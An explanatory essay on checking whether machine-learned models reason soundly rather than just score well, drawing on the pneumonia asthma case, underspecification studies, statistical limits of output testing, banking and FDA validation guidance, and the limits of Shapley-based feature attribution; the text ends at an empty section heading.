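# Validating the reasoning of a learned model rather than its outputs

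## What it means to check a model's reasoning and what output tests leave open

A learned model is a computer program that takes its behaviour from examples, such as how to turn a patient's record into a risk score or a photograph into a label. A programmer doesn't write these rules. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit the examples well. People who have to approve such a model mostly run it on new cases and count how often it is right. To validate its reasoning, they also have to find out whether it reaches the right answers for reasons that experts in the field would accept.

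A medical project of the 1990s shows how a model can do well on output tests even though its reasoning is unsound. Researchers compared several kinds of learned model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable if-then rules, derived a rule from the records that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

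That rule looks odd even to people without medical training. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, the modellers took the rule to the doctors, who said the pattern was probably real. Because doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

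The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. A hospital relying on a model that scores asthmatics as low-risk would send them home, without the intensive care that had kept their death rate down. Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care at the same hospitals. The asthma rule should even make the model slightly more accurate on such records.

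The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing scores 0.5.) The project chose logistic regression anyway. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but they worried about what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

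Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom about 11% died. They fitted a model that adds up separate curves, one for each feature or pair of features, so that a doctor can inspect each curve. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, patterns that researchers in the 1990s had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw a misleading curve in this model, but not in a neural network, which has no separate curves to edit.

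### Training, testing and the inside of a network

A model learns its behaviour from examples called training data. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* describes a set-up in which each example pairs an input x with the correct output y, and training yields a function f that gives an output for any x, including inputs not in the examples. Developers hold back some examples as test data; the pneumonia study trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. Usually both sets come from a random split of one collection, so a test score estimates only how well the model will do on further cases from the same source.

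A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them and applies a simple fixed function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its activations.

Anyone who has a model's weights can recompute every activation, stop partway, change a number and continue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is better access than natural scientists ever have to the objects they study, but that models are still hard to understand. A network can have billions of weights, and a concept such as asthma may not correspond to any single weight or activation.

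The difficulty is greatest for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are currently built around language models, which are very large neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The pneumonia models had a list of 46 named inputs, but language models have no such list, and there is no file of correct answers for much of what people ask them to do.

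### Three ways to agree with a field

We judge a model's reasoning by comparing it with domain theory, which is what experts in a field already accept about how its quantities depend on one another. This theory can be as exact as Newton's law of gravitation or as loose as a lender's rule that more missed payments mean more credit risk. A model can agree with it in three respects, which people often confuse.

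*Match in responses* means that the model's output changes with its inputs as domain theory requires, for all possible inputs and not only the test data. According to medical theory, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous for a patient who has not yet been treated. If two records x₀ and x₁ differ only in that x₁ includes asthma, the predicted risk f must therefore satisfy f(x₁) ≥ f(x₀). This must hold for every such pair, including those with combinations of age, temperature and blood pressure that no hospital has recorded. The asthma rule fails this standard because it lowers the predicted risk when asthma is present.

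*Match in causes used* means that the output depends on the quantities identified in domain theory as causes or grounds, not on stand-ins for them. In the pneumonia records, for example, the laboratory value blood urea nitrogen is recorded as zero when staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. The additive model gave those patients a lower risk, presumably because doctors skip the test for people who look healthy. The score therefore depended partly on a doctor's decision. That decision predicts survival well, but it isn't part of the patient's condition, and it would no longer help predict survival if the hospital began to test everyone.

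A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not a reason for it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. Split the input of a model f into legitimate quantities c and stand-ins s, such as the ink marks. The model's output should not depend on the stand-ins, so f(c, s) = f(c, s′) should hold for any two values s and s′.

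*Match in algorithm* means that the steps computed inside the model correspond to the steps of the theory. A network that predicts the gravitational pull between two bodies might multiply the masses and divide by the square of the distance, or it might interpolate between thousands of stored cases and produce nearly the same numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalize a closely related idea. They call an explanation faithful to a network to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's actual activations, so agreement in the final output is not enough.

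Match in responses and match in causes used both depend only on the model's input-output function. Running the model on every possible input would therefore settle both, and two programs that compute the same function will pass or fail each one together. Match in algorithm depends on the model's internal computation, so no amount of input-output data can settle it.

Covering every conceivable input is difficult in practice, because c and s tend to occur together in recorded data, as the cancer and the ink do. To see the effect of s alone, an investigator has to construct cases in which one varies without the other. This is easy enough with a table of patient data, where each variable has its own column, but harder with a photograph, where the ink is not recorded as a separate variable.

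The boundaries between these types of failure are not always sharp. The asthma rule uses a legitimate quantity in the wrong direction, so it fails to match in responses. One could equally say that asthma stood in for intensive care, in which case the rule also fails to match in the causes used. The classification depends on what the domain theory lists as a cause, and for which question.

### Whether all this deserves the name "reasoning"

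If reasoning is a process that leads from premises to a conclusion, then only match in algorithm is about reasoning, because the other two kinds of match concern the function a model computes, and a function is not a process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how it is physically implemented. Match in responses and match in causes used belong to the first level, and match in algorithm belongs to the second.

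Zerilli gives grounds for a looser usage. People justify a decision by citing beliefs and aims, such as a judge's belief that an offender was remorseful and the judge's wish to rehabilitate him. They don't describe the judge's neurons, and Zerilli classes human beings with deep networks as systems whose detailed workings a person can't follow. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar point about chess computers. It is much easier to predict their next move by assuming they want to win than by examining their circuits. Zerilli argues that this everyday kind of explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also tracks what the system does. On that view, someone who knows which quantities a decision depends on, and in which direction, knows the reasons for it.

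The dispute is smaller than it looks, because "reasons" and "reasoning" mean different things. Match in responses and match in causes used concern a model's reasons, the grounds on which its output depends, while match in algorithm concerns its reasoning in the narrow sense, the steps it works through. A model that worked through a correct theory step by step would respond as the theory requires and use the causes the theory names. Failure on either responses or causes used therefore proves that the model's process is not the theory's, but success on both does not establish what the process is. Evidence on any of the three kinds of match adds to *process-based assurance*, the grounds for trusting a model that come from how it reaches its answers and not only from how often they are right.

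### What a clean test record supports

Checking a model's reasoning would be optional if enough testing of its outputs could show that the model is trustworthy. Validators call such testing outcomes analysis. It compares a model's outputs with what happened in the world, and we can calculate how much it can show.

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure, and let p be its true failure rate. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this equation for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

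Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) published the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It works for n above about 30. Drug regulators also use it. When a side effect has not appeared in any trial, their guidance sets the upper limit of its frequency at 3/n, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

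If a model answers 3,000 test questions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. A bank that used such a model to score a million applications could not rule out a thousand bad decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million consecutive tests without a failure, each with a reliable answer to compare against. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

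Some uses require a failure rate far below one in a million. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took as their leading example a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They used Bayesian statistics to work out what an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after a program runs for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will survive a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so after a thousand failure-free hours, the chance that the next thousand will also be failure-free is one half. To have the same chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours, the observer must first watch 10⁹ failure-free hours, which would take more than 110,000 years with a single copy of the program.

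A strong prior opinion reduces the testing needed, but only because the observer's confidence then comes mainly from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, but is prepared to test for only 10³, must believe the median is around 10⁶ before the test begins. A good development record does not justify such a belief. After n successes in n projects, an observer who began in ignorance should give the next project a chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no means existed to validate such extreme dependability in systems that rely on complex software. They thought better statistics would not change this because there is too little evidence.

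Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their argument but corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What one can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also granted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle, meaning whatever decides that an answer was right, can be trusted. This matters a good deal for learned models, because running a million more test questions is often easy. The pneumonia records served as an oracle, and for most asthmatic patients they would have marked "low risk" as correct. A bound of 3/n on the rate of disagreement with those records does not limit the rate of errors that could kill patients.

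The bound also no longer applies when conditions change, because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another. An engineer can overload a beam and conclude that it is safe under normal loads. Software has no equivalent test because it fails on particular combinations of events that are not obvious, so passing many easy cases is little evidence that it will handle an unusual one.

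### Equal scores, different models

The 3/n rule concerns how much a test reveals about one finished model. D'Amour and colleagues studied the earlier step, in which training produces one of many possible models. They call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random initial weights.

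D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is the standard textbook model of an epidemic, in which people pass on the infection at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. In the early weeks, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data can determine only this difference. A rate of 0.3 per day with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.1, as does a rate of 0.15 with 20 infectious days, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 6% in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of β and D whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

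They then ran the experiment on real networks, training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same code and changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on some 300 million images, and repeated its last stage of training 30 times. They stress-tested all the models on versions of the ordinary test images with pixelation, blur or altered contrast, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

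| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy fell on damaged images, as expected, but the main finding is the spread between copies, shown in brackets. The ResNet copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but the spread was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. A copy's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the corrupted images. Accuracy varied much less on ObjectNet, but two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers there about half the time, compared with 16% on the ordinary test.

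The same thing happened in a medical system meant for real use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their last training stage, performed about equally well on images from the types of camera in the training data. On a new type of camera, their accuracy varied more than on the standard test. Two networks whose predicted probabilities had been equally reliable on the familiar cameras also differed in reliability on the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.007).

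Image corruption tests robustness, which is not quite the same as testing reasons. An experiment with BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, comes closer. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions, using different random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated well with human ratings, at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this gender lean and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. How much a version relied on gender as a shortcut depended on its seed, and the differences were hardly visible in the ordinary scores.

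Underspecification differs from the fault in the pneumonia data, where a model with the right rule would have scored lower on the test than one with the wrong rule. With underspecification, models with better and worse reasons score the same. This is more hopeful, because a developer can then require the better reasons without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues report signs that this is possible.

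The stress tests were all output tests, only better chosen, so the results are not a case against output tests in general. But somebody had to think of pixelation, or of a fifth type of camera, before anyone could test for it. The method also depends on training the same model dozens of times, which is practical for an image classifier of 2020 but hardly so for a frontier system, where users get one model and never see the others that the same training might have produced.

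### Same behaviour, different process

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had anticipated every possible conversation, as part of an argument about whether behaviour can ever be sufficient for intelligence. A typed conversation of limited length is one of a finite number of possible strings of characters. In Block's example, a team of people writes out all the strings in which one party's replies are sensible and stores them in the machine. Whatever the tester types, the machine finds a stored string that begins with the conversation so far and prints its next line. It would pass any test of conversation within the length limit. Block held that the machine has no intelligence, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the strings.

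Block needed only that such a machine be possible in principle, so his conceptual argument survives the usual objection that the table would be too large for the universe. If a lookup table and a thinker can share the same input-output function, then a model can match perfectly in responses and in causes used, yet still fail to match in algorithm.

A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries, far more than a network with a few billion weights could hold. If such a network correctly adds pairs drawn at random, it can't be looking up the answers and must have some procedure that exploits the structure of addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly tie a network's success on unseen data to structure that has formed inside it. This still leaves open which procedure the network uses, and researchers have found small networks that compute the same function by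 different algorithms.

Checking a model's reasoning is useful in practice because the algorithm is evidence about how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with identical behaviour, one of which computes soundly while the other depends on brittle heuristics. "Identical" here must mean identical on the tests that someone has run, since a brittle model will fail on some other input. If a validator could check every input, as when all the inputs fit in a small table, checking the algorithm too would add nothing to the safety of the outputs. It might still interest a scientist who wants to learn from the model, or an engineer who plans to modify it.

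### The case for going by results

A serious argument against all demands for good reasons starts from the fact that medicine has long accepted treatments on their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has stabilized patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories of mechanism have a poor record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. High doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A seemed a sensible way to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but researchers stopped a trial of the supplements early after finding more cancers and more deaths among those who took them.

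On this view, requiring a model to agree with domain theory means relying on the least dependable part of a field's knowledge. A hospital that rejects the more accurate model because nobody can follow it will also miss illnesses the model would have caught, and the doctor's judgement it relies on instead is hard to inspect too. Even the asthma rule correctly describes who dies under standard care, and a hospital could use it to find the patients for whom standard care is not enough. The error would be to use the rule to predict who would die without admission, because nobody had validated it for that.

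Checking a model against domain theory is only as reliable as the theory, and often the theory gives no guidance. In the pneumonia data, the risk curve for age jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues could think of explanations, such as retirement or a change in how doctors treat the very old, but they could not tell whether the jumps were real. A validator who changed the curve to fit expectations might have made the model worse.

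The medical precedent is narrower than it first appears, however, because a randomised trial is a much stronger test than one on held-back records. Investigators intervene by giving the drug to some patients and not others, then count what happens under conditions close to those of use. An equivalent trial of the pneumonia model would have let it decide which patients went home. That would have exposed the asthma rule, but it would have harmed patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter patients' care to collect unbiased data, which is why modellers have to rely on records.

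Testing a model's outputs is enough when conditions stay as they were during the trials, the outcome can be measured soon and without dispute, and there are enough trials for 3/n (the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures) to reach the failure rate that matters. A model that reads thousands of scans a week from the same machines, with biopsies to settle the doubtful ones, nearly meets these requirements. Even then, the result that matters is that of the doctor and model together, and a very accurate model whose output doctors misread may help patients less than a simpler one.

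The argument gradually weakens outside such settings. Aspirin is the same molecule in every bottle, but a learned model is used with new cameras and new populations, and when its developer releases a new version, the record of clean trials starts again from zero. It may take decades to learn whether a lender judged a thirty-year mortgage well, and the lender never learns whether a loan it refused would have been repaid. Where one failure would be a catastrophe, nobody can run as many trials as statistical confidence would require. Bank supervisors deal with slow outcomes and changing conditions, so in addition to outcomes analysis they ask about conceptual soundness, their term for whether a model's design, assumptions and construction are well founded.

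## How validators in banking, medicine and science judge a model's logic

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance divides validation into three tasks: evaluating a model's conceptual soundness, monitoring the model in use, and outcomes analysis (OCC, 2011).

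Validators judged conceptual soundness under SR 11-7 by reading the developers' documentation and the evidence for their choice of method and variables. The developers' judgement had to be consistent with published research and sound industry practice. A credit model therefore needed an explanation of why it included a variable such as the number of recent loan applications, even if its forecasts had been good.

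On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The three tasks remain, and a validator still assesses a model's design, assumptions, data and construction. But the agencies now write that evaluating theoretical construction "may be important for some models", while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

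This makes sense because a model made of hundreds of decision trees has no theoretical derivation to review. A validator who insisted on one would have to reject the model or accept a story the developers made up afterwards. But the two substitutes are very different kinds of evidence. Benchmarking compares one model's outputs with another's, and SR 11-7 had placed it under monitoring, not conceptual soundness. Two models that learned from the same records can make the same mistake. In the pneumonia project, both the rule-learner of the 1990s and the additive model of 2015 rated asthma as protective, so benchmarking one against the other would have falsely reassured a validator. Disagreement between models is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong.

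Outcomes analysis has changed less. Banks still use methods such as back-testing, in which they run the model on past data and check its forecasts. Experts question the model's logic, and the agencies say that where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, outcome tests also help to evaluate that judgement.

The new text is also weaker because it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor handling of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change.

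### What the US guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain in scope. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools still fall under the risk-management expectations that apply to everything a bank does, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said much the same. But no US text defines conceptual soundness for a language model.

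The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they do not seem to have done so by early December 2026. An OCC report from the spring listed lack of explainability and validation methods that the industry is still working out among the problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

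The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the agency's own examiners on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, including quite ordinary AI, under an executive order of that autumn. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at the consequences of failure more than at technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting.

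Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks. Explainability is one of many factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use by risk, and existing principles for validating models "may be instructive". Most of the suggested controls concern what a system may do, who approves its actions and how the bank recovers if it fails. These controls can limit the damage from bad reasoning even if no one has examined the reasoning.

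Banks often buy such systems from vendors, which makes them even harder to examine. SR 26-2 acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology even for the models it covers, but the bank is still supposed to understand the vendor model's conceptual soundness.

### What a validator does with a credit model

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) in Wells Fargo's model-risk department worked through an example model. They simulated 50,000 credit-card customers based on the distributions of real credit-bureau data, with ten inputs for each customer and a record of whether the customer defaulted within 18 months. Because the data are simulated, the example demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about how real credit models behave.

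A validator first checks the assumptions, such as whether 18 months is long enough for bad loans to become apparent and whether the customers in the data are similar to the people who will apply. Someone who knows the loan market also has to decide how much it matters that the records cover only applicants the lender accepted.

Validators then run sign checks. Before looking at the fitted model, experts write down whether each input should raise or lower the predicted risk. In the Wells Fargo example, they required risk to fall as the applicant's credit history grew longer, and to rise with three measures of late payment and two counts of recent credit inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's file). They required no direction for the other four inputs, which measured balances and how much of their credit applicants were using. Domain theory therefore covered only six of the ten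 inputs, even in consumer lending, a field with decades of experience.

In a simple weighted sum, the validator uses the sign of each weight to tell whether an input raises or lowers the result. The signs can mislead when inputs overlap. If two inputs both count late payments, fitting may give one a large positive weight and the other a small negative one, even though the predicted risk still rises when both counts increase together. The negative weight looks like an error in the model's logic but may only reflect the duplicated data.

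A neural network has no single weight per input, so validators often draw a partial dependence plot. They set one input to the same value for every customer, average the model's predictions, and repeat this with other values to get a curve. Nair and colleagues had constrained their network to respect the six expected directions, and its curves followed them. The curves for average card balance and card utilisation bent in the middle, and the one for total balance had a more complicated shape. The experts had stated no expectation for these, so there was nothing to check them against. An average can also hide a fault. If predicted risk wrongly falls for a tenth of customers and rises for the rest, the curve may still go up.

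In sensitivity analysis, the validator changes one or more inputs slightly and checks that the output changes by a plausible amount. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model should have no sudden jumps, which rules out the common practice of sorting applicants into bands and giving everyone in a band the same score. Two applicants with almost identical records can fall on either side of a boundary, and the bank has no sensible explanation for treating them differently. Any approval cut-off also separates nearly identical people, which weakens the argument a little, but with a smooth model the bank can at least tell both applicants that they were close to the cut-off.

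The validator then compares the model with a challenger, usually a simpler one. If a logistic regression predicts almost as well, the bank has to justify the extra complexity. Nair and colleagues compared their constrained network with an unconstrained one. On the 5,000 test customers, the constrained network reached an AUC of 0.797 and the unconstrained one reached 0.787. One split of simulated data is weak evidence that constraints improve accuracy, but they did not reduce it here. The unconstrained network had done slightly better on the training data, 0.810 against 0.807, so its extra flexibility may have led it to fit noise.

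Finally, Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific principal reasons to people it refuses. *Bank AI Audits*, a guide from the compliance publisher Regulatory Council, stresses that this applies however complex the model is, and also to generative tools that SR 26-2 leaves out. A reason from a standard list is not enough if it does not reflect the actual basis for the refusal. The guide suggests that auditors check a sample of refusals to see whether the stated reasons match what drove the decisions. This is a form of process-based assurance, and to provide it the bank needs some way to trace a model's output to the inputs responsible.

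### Feature attribution with two inputs

Validators usually judge a model's logic by feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project among its participants.

Suppose a lender's model uses only missed payments and the share of the card limit in use, and predicts these risks of default:

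| | 20% of limit in use | 80% of limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 4% | 10% |
| Two missed payments | 12% | 24% |

The lender refuses an applicant with two missed payments and 80% card use, whose predicted risk is 24%. It compares this applicant with a reference applicant who has no missed payments, 20% card use and a predicted risk of 4%, to work out how much of the 20-percentage-point difference is due to each input.

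The answer depends on which input changes first. Starting from the reference applicant, adding the missed payments first raises the risk from 4% to 12%, or 8 points. If card use has already gone up to 80%, adding the missed payments raises the risk from 10% to 24%, or 14 points. Shapley's rule takes the average over the possible orders:

- missed payments: (8 + 14)/2 = 11 points
- card use: (6 + 12)/2 = 9 points

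The contributions add up to 20, as they should. With K inputs the rule becomes

φₖ = Σ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input k, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before k.

Methods differ in how they fill in the remaining inputs. Nair and colleagues used baseline Shapley, which takes the values from a single reference applicant. It requires 2ᴷ runs of the model for K inputs, or 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, averages over a population instead.

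Nair and colleagues applied their method to a simulated applicant whose predicted risk of default was 29.4%, above the 25% cut-off. They compared this applicant with a reference applicant whose risk was 1.6%, measuring the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which such models are usually fitted. Length of credit history accounted for about 60% of the difference and inquiries in the past year for 31%. A bank could cite these factors directly as reasons in a refusal letter.

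### Why an attribution chart does not establish domain logic

One difficulty is that the reasons for a refusal depend on which reference applicant the lender picks, even when the model and the refused applicant stay the same. In the two-input example, suppose the lender picks a reference applicant who also uses 80% of the card limit. Card use then contributes nothing, and missed payments account for the entire difference of 14 points.

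The mathematics of Shapley values does not determine which reference to use, and Nair and colleagues discuss several choices. Lenders commonly use a reference near the best possible values, while the applicant might prefer the nearest point at which the loan would have been approved. The applicant would learn more from the second about how to get a loan next time, but that reference differs from person to person and depends on a boundary that the bank has only estimated.

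Overlapping inputs cause a deeper problem. In the Wells Fargo example, one input counts accounts that fell behind in the past twelve months and another counts those that fell behind in the past six. A second refused applicant had four late accounts in the past twelve months, two of them in the past six, while the reference applicant had none. To divide the difference in the model's output among the inputs, the method has to run the model on an applicant with two late accounts in the past six months and none in the past twelve, which is impossible. The network still returns a number, which the method uses in the explanation.

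Nair and colleagues warn about combinations of inputs far from the data and recommend treating related inputs as one group. Grouping makes the explanation easier to read but changes the figures. For the second applicant, the two measures of debt together contributed −0.173 when the method treated them separately and −0.328 when it treated them as a group. The share due to length of credit history rose from 26.5% to 30.2%. A modeller chose the groups, so the result depends partly on expert judgement even though it looks purely mechanical.

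A validator can avoid impossible applicants by averaging only over people who resemble the real one, as the original definition of SHAP does. But an input can then receive credit even if the model doesn't use it. For example, if a model depends only on income and a second input is an exact copy of income, each input gets half the credit, because knowing either one reveals the prediction equally well. A validator checking whether the model uses the right causes would conclude that it relies on both, even though changing the copy alone would have no effect.

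Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover any method that is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference in output, and linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a validator uses such a method to decide whether a model's output rises when a certain input rises a little. Sensitivity is the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of saying no when the answer is no. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, sensitivity plus specificity cannot exceed 1 in the worst case. Guessing yes with probability q, without looking at the model, gives sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q, so in the worst case the method does no better than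 guessing.

A model with one input shows why. Two lenders' models predict these default risks from the number of missed payments:

| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| Second model | 4% | 10% | 16% | 12% | 8% |

For an applicant with three missed payments and a reference applicant with none, any complete method must attribute +8 points to missed payments in both models, so the two charts are identical. But the second model would predict a lower risk for this applicant after another missed payment, which contradicts a lender's domain theory. A contribution of zero doesn't show that a model ignores an input either. If the second model's risk at three missed payments were 4.1%, the contribution would be almost zero, even though the model depends heavily on missed payments.

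So a validator who sees a positive bar for missed payments for every refused applicant has not established match in responses. The bar summarises the distance between two points, while the domain rule covers the whole path between them and what lies beyond it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Here, running the model at two and four missed payments exposes the fault.

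The theorem is about the worst case, and attribution can still be useful. In an additive model, each contribution is the difference between two points on that input's curve, and a chart of the pneumonia model would have shown asthma lowering the risk. If the validator has separately proved that risk never falls as missed payments rise, the second model above is impossible and a positive bar has a clear meaning. In that case, though, the proof establishes the domain logic, and the chart only divides the result among the inputs. Attribution is a reasonable way to find suspicious behaviour, but a poor basis for approving a flexible model.

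### Other regulators

Regulators elsewhere also look beyond accuracy, but they differ in how much weight they give to explanation. In 2023, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority set out five principles for banks in supervisory statement SS1/23, one of which calls for validation by people independent of the model's developers. Under the statement, banks may consider a model's interpretability and explainability when judging how complex it is, and hence how much scrutiny it needs. Opacity doesn't disqualify a model, but experts have to decide how much additional checking would compensate for it.

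Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a revised guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, so AI falls under the supervisor's general rules for models. The US agencies have excluded the newest kinds of AI from their general rules.

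The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework in January 2025 for AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first defines the question and the model's context of use, meaning its role in answering that question. The company then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans and runs tests in proportion to the risk, documents them, and judges whether the model is adequate for its role.

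One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the pneumonia project. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model identifies low-risk trial participants, who can go home after their dose instead of being monitored in hospital. The model's output alone would determine who is monitored, and an error could kill someone, so the FDA rates the risk as high. The agency asks for details of the model's inputs, its structure and the reasons for choosing it. But it defines "credibility" as trust in the model's performance in a given context of use, which leaves the company and the agency's reviewers to judge whether the model's reasoning must also make medical sense.

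### Structure and behaviour in simulation science

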